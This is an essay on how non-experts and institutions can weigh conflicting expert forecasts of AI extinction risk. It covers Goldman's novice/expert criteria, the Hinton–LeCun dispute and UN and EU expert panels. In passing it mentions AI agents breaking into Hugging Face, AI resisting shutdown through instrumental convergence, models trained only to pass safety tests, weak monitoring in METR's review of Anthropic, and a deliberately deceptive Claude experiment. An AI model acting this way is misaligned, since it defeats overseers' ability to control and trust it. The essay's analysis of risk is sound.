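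The answer to one question rarely changes a forecast much, because people have already allowed for the answers they expect. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a question they count as fairly informative. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 1%.

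The concerned group most wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much about catastrophic risk from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which is closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted, but LeCun's calm reaction suggests that such events won't persuade everyone.

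### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition was remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that experts develop reliable intuition when their environment is regular enough to provide useful cues and they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one study could tell that newborn babies had dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock traders also get plenty of practice, but public information contains few cues about which share will rise.

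Experts also tend to be good at some tasks in their field and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly. Experts' confidence doesn't reliably show them where their skill ends, so an AI researcher may feel as sure about extinction as about a bug in a training run.

Questions about what current AI systems can do usually meet both conditions. A tester can try something, see the result within minutes and repeat it thousands of times, although a new model may not follow the old patterns.

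The pace of AI progress has been fairly regular, and forecasters can check predictions about next year's test scores soon enough to learn from them. But Kahneman and Klein found that formulas tend to beat people when cues are weak, because formulas use those cues consistently. This fits the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where extending the trend worked better than individual judgment. Forecasters can't get feedback on predictions for 2050 in time to learn from it.

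Control is harder because the quick feedback researchers get on safeguards for current models can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting typhoid but was infecting patients by examining their tongues without washing his hands. Similarly, a company that retrains a model until it passes a safety test could be teaching it only to pass the test, which would make staff more confident without making the model safer. Nobody has had any practice controlling systems far more capable than today's.

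A hospital manager may learn within months how staff respond to a new AI tool, but the effects of AI on whole societies are much less regular. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting offers essentially no useful cues. Their conditions barely apply to moral questions. No later event will show that a philosopher overestimated how much extinction matters, so philosophers have to earn trust through arguments that others can examine.

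A forecast of extinction depends on the pace of AI progress, control and society's response over many decades, so it fails both conditions. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for the subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run questions that stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

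### Whether governments should use the numbers

People can sometimes estimate a risk without practice if they have a good theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters of AI extinction have no such theory and no similar past events to count, so their probabilities are guesses. Even within the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less.

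The wording of a question may affect forecasts as much as the evidence does. When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute that ran the XPT expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the commenters who discussed this knew of no test of it.

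Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a track record settles whether to trust a forecaster on catastrophic risk. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

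These figures are so large because results on ordinary questions obscure the few on which the forecasters differ. A test made up only of rare events would work much faster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million, and none happens. If 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would have been only about 5%. Such a test could therefore, in principle, detect forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. But nobody could find 300 events that resemble AI causing extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that success on other questions may not carry over to this one.

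They also argue on political grounds that governments owe an explanation to people whose freedom they restrict, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, where people can demonstrate skill, but reject using forecasts of extinction to justify restrictions on AI development. If they had to choose, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts, because they think past research shows that trained forecasters do better. That research is more limited than they suggest. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

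Molly Hickman, who worked on the study of sceptics and concerned experts and later joined Metaculus, disagrees. She argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) that probabilities can usefully inform policy even for unique events, partly because they make it possible to hold forecasters to account. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers added that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

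Governments can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a number, because their decisions imply one. Suppose a law costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that society values at $100 trillion. On costs and benefits alone, the law is worth passing if

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

where p is the chance of disaster without the law. That makes the threshold 0.1%, and anyone who rejects the law as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower. Price's argument about small chances of disaster also needs at least a rough estimate of how small they are.

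The example also shows when the experts' disagreement matters. The law would be worth passing whether p were 3% or 0.38%. If it cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions. Some of the sceptics in Rosenberg's study thought that even a 1% risk was high, and one thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the law's effect on the risk is another guess. They would rather have policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but it doesn't help with a costly law that is worth having only if the danger is real.

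In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An expert who says 25% might be 25% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another might be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the rest. Both can summarise their views as 25%, because a quarter of the evidence each has points to catastrophe. But new evidence could easily change the second expert's estimate, so a legislator who relied on it would have more reason to pay for research and to choose rules that are easy to revise.

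## How a non-expert can weigh disagreeing experts

Legislators who hear one expert put the risk of extinction at 15% and another put it close to zero can't check either figure themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Physicists can judge another physicist by comparing opinions on physics, but a novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to say which expert is right, and can't become an expert before having to decide. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates already wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

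The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople who rely on experts must trust them blindly. Goldman thought they could do better, just as a juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. He suggested five kinds of evidence that might help laypeople judge experts: the arguments they offer, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

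Hinton and LeCun are a hard case because they are so evenly matched as experts. Hinton puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. LeCun puts it close to zero, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French news report. Bengio sides with Hinton.

### The arguments

Hinton expects AI systems to try to "get more control" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said on CNN that a baby controlling its mother is the only case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*). He wants developers to build something like a mother's instincts into AI. Bengio argues that machines much smarter than people, with their own goal of self-preservation, would compete with humanity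 (*Yoshua Bengio, parrain de l'IA, met en garde contre le risque d'extinction*).

LeCun answers that the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. In 2023 he added that the people who want to dominate others aren't the most intelligent, according to Business Today's *'Completely ridiculous'*. He also rejected a "hard take-off", in which an AI system improves itself to superhuman level almost as soon as someone turns it on, arguing that no real process stays exponential for long.

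Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which anyone can. How a neural network acquires goals is esoteric, but a novice can judge some of the other arguments. LeCun may well be right that clever people don't necessarily want power, but Bengio's argument doesn't require AI to want power for its own sake. An AI could resist shutdown because it has to keep running to achieve its goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Hinton's claim about mothers and babies is also open to doubt, since ministers often direct civil servants who are cleverer than they are, though the gap in intelligence he has in mind is much larger.

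Goldman suggests that novices who can't judge the experts' arguments watch how each expert responds to the other's. If one keeps offering rebuttals and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing the subject. Grundmann, in a later chapter, *Experts*, doubts that performance in debate deserves much weight, because a quack may debate as well as a real expert.

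The public could try this in June 2023, when Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Canada. Bengio's side argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a swing of three percentage points towards LeCun's side, while the blog Global Nerdy reports four. LeCun's side won because of that swing, although a clear majority still voted with Bengio's. Such a small swing is little reason to think that LeCun knows more than Bengio.

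Listening to the arguments is more useful for finding out what the experts disagree about. LeCun called Hinton's proposal "a simplified version" of his own, which is to design AI systems that can only pursue the goals people give them, within guardrails. According to The Decoder, the guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not running people over. LeCun also thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, and expects careful engineering to make it about as safe as aircraft (Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*). So both men think powerful AI is possible and needs built-in protection, but they disagree about whether developers will get that protection right in time. LeCun told Forlini that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are "totally preventable", but companies may still fail to prevent them.

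### Counting the experts who agree

A novice might try to break the tie by asking which side has more experts. Suppose the novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Then an expert who is right 70% of the time endorses it. Such an expert would endorse the claim with a probability of 70% if it were true and 30% if it were false, so the odds become 7 to 3 and the novice should be 70% confident. Each further expert who reaches the same conclusion independently multiplies the odds again. For three experts the odds are

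(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

or 12.7 to 1, which justifies about 93% confidence.

But if the second and third experts just repeat what the first one says, they would have agreed whether the claim was true or false. Their agreement multiplies the odds by one, so the novice should still be 70% confident. Goldman shows that this also applies to people who follow the first expert only some of the time, provided they are as likely to follow when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. If they agree 80% of the time in either case, their agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, which is again one.

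Most real experts are in between. Suppose each of the other two agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 70% of the time when the first is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the first is right by 9/7, so if both agree, the novice should be about 79% confident that all three are right. A small group can even outweigh a large one. If a hundred people have copied one expert, and two equally reliable experts independently disagree, the novice should be only 30% confident that the hundred are right.

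Open letters are hard to interpret. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not. Many signatories had worked together, read the same books or learned the argument from one another, so their signatures count for less than hundreds of independent judgements would. The list also leaves out everyone who read the statement and disagreed. And the statement gives no probability, so people who thought the risk was 1% and people who thought it was 50% could both sign it.

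Some signatures count for more than others. Goldman gives extra weight to people who examined someone else's reasons and could have rejected them. Bengio spent most of his career unworried, so he clearly doesn't just repeat what Hinton says. But the two aren't fully independent. LeCun recalls that the three of them were trying to revive interest in neural networks about fifteen years ago (LeCun and Manyika 2026). Rapid progress in chatbots also alarmed both Bengio and Hinton within a few months, so if one misread it, the other may have too. Sceptics influence one another as well, so the signatures on a letter from LeCun's admirers wouldn't be fully independent either.

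Grundmann thinks agreement is still the best guide laypeople have, if they use it in two steps. They should first accept working scientists as experts in a minimal sense, because science selects trained people and rewards them for criticising one another. Then they should believe what a large majority of those scientists agree on. This works for the causes of climate change. On extinction from AI, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all pass the first step, but the second doesn't help because there is no large majority view. About half of the AI researchers in the latest ESPAI survey put the risk at 10% or more, so Hinton's estimate is at least not unusual.

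### What prizes and citations certify

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement. An institution that awards a degree certifies that the holder has mastered the methods and basic facts its experts consider essential. A credential is therefore most useful when those experts know the answer to the question at hand.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for making neural networks work. The three won another prize together in 2025, according to LeCun and Manyika, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. These prizes are excellent reasons to believe any of them about how a neural network learns, but they don't show who is right about extinction, because no prize committee was judging that. Hinton's Nobel Prize is a weak reason to side with him on that question, since laureates can be wrong outside the work they won for. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and still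 promoted high doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which clinical trials didn't support.

Other eminent scientists are also sceptical. One is Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning whom the journal Science has described as the most influential computer scientist. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and considers the current alarm very harmful.

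Citation counts measure how often other researchers mention someone's work. A researcher who uses a method usually cites the paper that introduced it, so a high count mainly shows that the work was useful or at least well known. Grundmann points out that survey articles and controversial papers are cited unusually often, and that both prizes and citations reflect past expertise. Peter Duesberg, for example, was a famous virologist before he began to deny that HIV causes AIDS. Counting only citations to work on AI safety would be more relevant, but it would favour the worried side, as a poll of safety specialists does.

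A novice can therefore use credentials as a reason to take all of these scientists more seriously than a commentator who has never studied AI, but not to decide between LeCun and Hinton.

### Money and standing

Goldman thinks that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, the novice should trust the other. Interests can also distort honest opinions. He cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

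Both sides of the dispute over extinction have something to gain. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The company is developing "world models", which learn from the physical world, because LeCun thinks that improving language models is a slow route to human-level AI. If language models became superintelligent in the next few years, his investors would have backed the wrong approach. He was already dismissing the danger in 2023, before the company existed, but he was working for Meta, which also develops AI.

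Leaving Google removed a financial reason for Hinton to play down the risk, but his warnings have since brought him a much larger audience than his research did. Bengio depends on research funding. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a donor-funded non-profit working on safer AI, and donors are more likely to give if they think AI is dangerous. Book sales matter more for allies on each side. Yudkowsky and Soares are selling *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the debate, published a guide to AI in 2019. An author may also find it awkward to abandon a book's argument in public.

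People also care about their standing among friends and colleagues. Jordan told Cerf that young employees who resign from AI companies get to feel virtuous and look important, and that they aren't really giving up money, as they claim, because they already have their stock options. This doesn't quite fit Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested, although he may have had some from OpenAI. Sceptics have reputations to protect as well. LeCun told Forlini that effective altruism is "super toxic" and that its followers in AI labs suffer from paranoia, so agreeing with them now would be embarrassing. An effective altruist who stopped worrying about AI might lose friends and perhaps a job.

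LeCun's accusations show how easily people can overuse this kind of evidence. He has described the companies' warnings as a commercial strategy to get governments to restrict open-source AI, but he also told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "completely deluded". The two charges don't fit together well, because if Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings.

LeCun probably has the largest financial interest of the three, but it bears mainly on what he says about language models. It bears less on what he says about whether intelligent machines would seek power, because his company wants to build intelligent machines too. A novice could reasonably discount his claims about language models more than his claims about power-seeking.

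### Checking track records

Goldman suspects that track records are the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise.

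Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all passed one test of this kind. They believed in neural networks when few others did, and anyone who has used a chatbot can see that they were right. But since all three were right about this, it gives no reason to prefer one of them, and their separate predictions are harder to use.

Many experts' predictions are too vague to check. In June 2026 LeCun said there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2027. That prediction has a date, but AI models already prove famous theorems while failing at much ordinary work, so people could argue about whether they count as geniuses. He also says nobody will reach human-level AI just by making language models bigger. If a language model gets there after extra training by trial and error, he could say that size alone wasn't enough.

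People also remember predictions selectively, so Hinton's critics bring up his mistake about radiologists and his admirers mention that he was right about neural networks. A fair score would need a complete list of his predictions, written down before anyone knew the outcomes, and nobody seems to have kept one for him or for LeCun.

Even when something has clearly happened, it may take an expert to say whose prediction it supports. A novice can't count the Hugging Face break-in as evidence for either Bengio or LeCun without first deciding which of them has explained it correctly.

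Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and survival is only weak evidence against a low estimate. Suppose a novice thinks Hinton and LeCun are equally likely to be right, and takes their estimates of the chance of extinction in the next three decades to be 15% and zero. Survival then has a probability of 85% on Hinton's view and 100% on LeCun's. If humanity survives, the novice should be about 54% confident in LeCun, up from 50% thirty years earlier.

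A complete record could also mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, and everyone could see how accurate everyone else's predictions were. Most scientists also adjusted their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. They were less accurate than scientists who used only their own tosses, and a scientist's prestige became a much poorer guide to who was right. This happened because a few scientists were lucky early on, and the others copied them before the records were informative. Everyone's opinions then became so similar that good judgment was hard to detect. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before trusting anyone's record.

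The simulated scientists shared only their conclusions. Real scientists also share data and criticise one another's reasoning, which should make blind copying rarer. But Huang's warning still seems worth taking seriously for AI, where many people defer to a few pioneers with one spectacular success.

### Levy's objection

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant, but argues that novices lack the expertise to settle a lasting dispute with them.

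Agreement among scientists is weak evidence if they have copied one another, yet all scientists rely heavily on colleagues. A biologist may accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors often can't repeat one another's work. Only someone who knows the field can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Citations are also hard for a novice to interpret, because dissenters can always say that the mainstream refuses to cite them. So are track records when experts disagree about the results, as economists and epidemiologists still do about whether Covid lockdowns did more good than harm. Levy compares a novice who tries to judge such matters to an expert who passes judgment in a field outside their own.

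Levy thinks people judge experts by extending the trust they already have. Whether someone trusts a professor from a well-known university, for example, depends on whether they already trust such universities. The criteria therefore help people who already trust reliable institutions, but do little for those who don't or who have no idea whom to believe. Levy concedes that "trust well" may not be very useful advice.

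Levy would rather improve the conditions in which people choose whom to believe. When trade expanded and buyers no longer knew the sellers, societies found substitutes for personal reputation, such as trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants something similar for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to find than charlatans. He admits that this could give governments or companies too much power. It would be especially difficult for AI risk, because someone would first have to decide which experts are reliable, and people already disagree about that.

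Levy's main examples are climate change and vaccines, where most specialists agree and the dissenters can sound just as expert. A novice who investigates such a question alone may reject a well-founded consensus. There is no consensus on extinction from AI, so investigating it alone would do less harm. Levy's argument is also stronger against novices who try to decide which expert is right than against those who only want to know how unsure they should be. For example, it takes expertise to show that LeCun is wrong about guardrails, but much less to notice that he hasn't yet shown they will work.

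### A procedure for readers

A reader with a few hours to spare could go through these steps:

1. Write down the exact question, with a date, and check that the experts are answering it.
2. Find out what each expert has done that bears on the question, and ignore prizes for anything else.
3. Identify the point on which they disagree, and see whether each has answered the other's best argument about it.
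4. Treat experts who got their opinion from the same source as one expert, and look for people who declined to sign as well as those who signed.
5. List what each expert would lose by changing sides, starting with the one you find more convincing.
6. Look for predictions with dates, including the ones that failed.
7. If nobody is clearly ahead, give each expert some weight instead of choosing one.

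If a reader takes Hinton's estimate as 15%, the middle of his range, and LeCun's as zero, weighting the two equally gives a risk of 7.5%. Giving LeCun three times as much weight as Hinton reduces it to about 4%. To get below 1%, the reader would have to give LeCun more than 14 times as much weight, and nothing in their arguments, credentials, interests or records justifies such a big difference.

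But the result depends on whom the reader includes, and an expert can move the average by exaggerating. If Hinton had said 60% instead, the equal-weight average would have risen to 30% without any new evidence. The weights are also personal judgments, so two careful readers could follow the same steps and reach estimates of 3% and 10%.

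## How panels, surveys and employers choose AI experts

Organisations that survey or appoint AI experts must first decide who counts as one, and most put their rule in writing.

### A survey of people who work on AI risk

In late 2025 a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, which consults experts through repeated anonymous questionnaires. The experts first rated the risks in September and could add reasons. In October and again in November, the researchers showed everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and let them change their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and reading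 other people's reasons helps when experts disagree only because they understood a definition differently. But the method can't correct for an unbalanced selection of experts.

People qualified if they had spent at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a think tank, or had made at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Neither route required a degree in computer science. Of the 272 people who qualified, only three did so through research alone.

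Of the 227 people who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations and 4% (nine people) at frontier AI companies. People from AI labs were eligible, so something else kept their number down, perhaps the choice of whom to invite or the companies' caution.

The researchers sent 826 invitations to people they had identified or other participants had recommended, and 163 of those invited took part. The other participants presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Participants decided which of the 24 risks they were experts in and rated only those. On average they claimed expertise in more than eight, which is a lot for one person when the list includes cyberattacks, unemployment and environmental harm.

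The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies take no new precautions. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. These figures are high partly because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

The entry rule probably raised the figures too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that experts may worry most about the risks they have chosen to study. At least one risk, overreliance on AI, appears to be an exception to the second point. It came eighth when all participants named their top three concerns, but only 20th for severity when the people who claimed expertise in it did the rating.

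The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the bank's employees co-wrote it. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

### How the guest list changes the answer

ESPAI invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their topic. Someone who improves film recommendations can therefore take part, though they would not qualify for the Delphi study. A philosopher with two years at a safety organisation, or an engineer who trains models at Anthropic and publishes nothing, would qualify for the Delphi study but not for ESPAI.

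LEAP recruits prominent people from several professions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel as including top AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Many of its economists and think-tank researchers would not qualify for ESPAI. LEAP counts superforecasters as a separate group, so a record of accurate forecasts doesn't qualify anyone as an expert there.

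*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Inviting different experts could therefore easily change a panel's result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI risk specialists put the chance of some disaster at 20% on average and other AI researchers put it at 5%. A panel with nine risk specialists for every other researcher would report an average of 18.5%, while one with the opposite mix would report 6.5%, and a newspaper could accurately attribute either figure to "AI experts".

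### The UN and EU panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. The open call listed AI safety among the core AI fields, along with machine learning and robotics, and also invited people who use AI in areas such as health or who study its ethics and governance (CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*). The members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Galanos's definition of an AI expert would exclude Ressa, but a journalist may know more than most programmers about how technology affects politics.

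The European Union's panel has the narrower job of advising on how to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and proven scientific impact. Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, including cybersecurity, risk assessment and measuring computing power. Forecasting AI's capabilities and risks also counted. Most of the 60 people the Commission chose work in academia, including the economist Jakub Growiec, the law professor Michèle Finck and the philosopher Judith Simon.

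| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | Advice on enforcing the AI Act |
| Members | 40 | 60 |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Who appoints them | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Nationality | At most two from any country | Normally one to three from each country in the European Economic Area, who must fill at least 48 places |
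| Private companies | Members include people from the private sector | Nobody may work for, or have a contract with, a company that provides AI systems |
| Declaration of interests | Required | Required and published |

The European Commission set the EU's nationality rule in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, blames national governments for it. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone fully prepared for such unfamiliar technology. He wanted specialists who had tested advanced models from outside the companies that develop them, including people in their 20s and 30s, rather than a "panel of retirees".

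The regulation let the Commission leave a country out if no applicant was good enough, but all 27 member states got at least one place. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 members from outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum. The quota may therefore have kept out some stronger foreign candidates, though that doesn't mean any particular member is weak. But the panel advises national authorities and needs their trust, which is a reason to include someone from each country.

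Critics of the UN panel worry more about independence. Its members must disclose their interests, but in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that no individual declarations appeared with the first report. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of improper influence. They also objected that the panel warned about companies testing their own products, then relied heavily on the companies' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. They thought the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members.

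Governments can also influence a panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* blames political expediency for a vague founding resolution that didn't say how the panel would set its procedures. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments would have similar control over the AI panel, although the UN's FAQ says the AI panel's findings don't need UN approval.

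Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. Governments tend to nominate people they already know and trust, which helps a report get read but may exclude critics they find awkward.

Bengio also sits on the EU panel, so he belongs to all three bodies. The EU panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, co-authored the Delphi study, many of whose authors also answered its questions. Five of the panel's 60 members, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of one research centre at Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge's *CFI members appointed to EU scientific panel*. These people all know the subject well, so it would be strange to leave any of them out. But by Goldman's reasoning, if all these bodies warn of the same danger, their warnings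 shouldn't count as independent opinions.

### Independence and access

The EU excludes company employees, and with them nearly everyone who has worked with unreleased models. It does admit former employees, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI, but their knowledge of a company's models soon goes out of date. Applicants have to declare any relevant jobs, consulting work and research funding from the past five years.

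Anthropic has tried another arrangement, showing outsiders material that the public can't see. In August 2026 it published a report in which it argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they said that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

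The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled expert who had read only the public version could not have known this.

In return, Anthropic could redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. Their criticism suggests the veto didn't intimidate them. But readers can judge such an arrangement only by the published reviews, and a company with a veto could block the most damaging one.

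METR got much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. Anthropic redacted some material this time. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it reported that the public version left out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

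The access seems to have corrected METR's expectations. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the results, that METR's team, who evaluate AI full-time, hadn't expected from public information that AI would speed up the work substantially. The team concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

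The review that used only one internal document was published in full, while the one that used extensive private data was published with redactions. Two reviews are too few to show a pattern, but it would be natural for companies to redact more when evaluators see more. Readers then have to take more of the conclusion on trust, which makes the evaluators' independence more important.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Few people understand AI models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another, so a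 rule this strict might leave nobody to do the job. That is a good reason to accept some personal ties, even though they can still do harm.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever access it grants. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike Anthropic, which made its promise voluntarily, a bank can't remove its supervisors.

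The EU panel can ask the Commission to demand information from an AI company if at least 20 of the panel's 60 members agree that a task requires it. The Commission's AI Office first decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can withhold material from the experts if it expects a security risk. This access doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. But the experts have to know what to ask for, while an evaluator inside the company may come across a problem that nobody outside had thought of.

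### What employers look for

Nearly all the Delphi experts qualified through their jobs, so the employers who hired them had, in effect, already decided that they were experts.

Even leading AI companies don't always require a computer science degree. Anthropic hired the philosophers Askell and Carlsmith, and OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, who had also studied philosophy. These are well-known cases, so they don't show how often companies hire people with similar backgrounds.

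The skills an expert needs depend on the job. Evan Hubinger's plan to build a deceptive version of Claude needed people who could train a model, and a candidate who couldn't write working code would have been of little use, whatever their degree. Someone also had to decide what would count as deception and what result would show that training had removed it. A good philosopher or psychologist could help with that, provided they talked to the people running the experiment.

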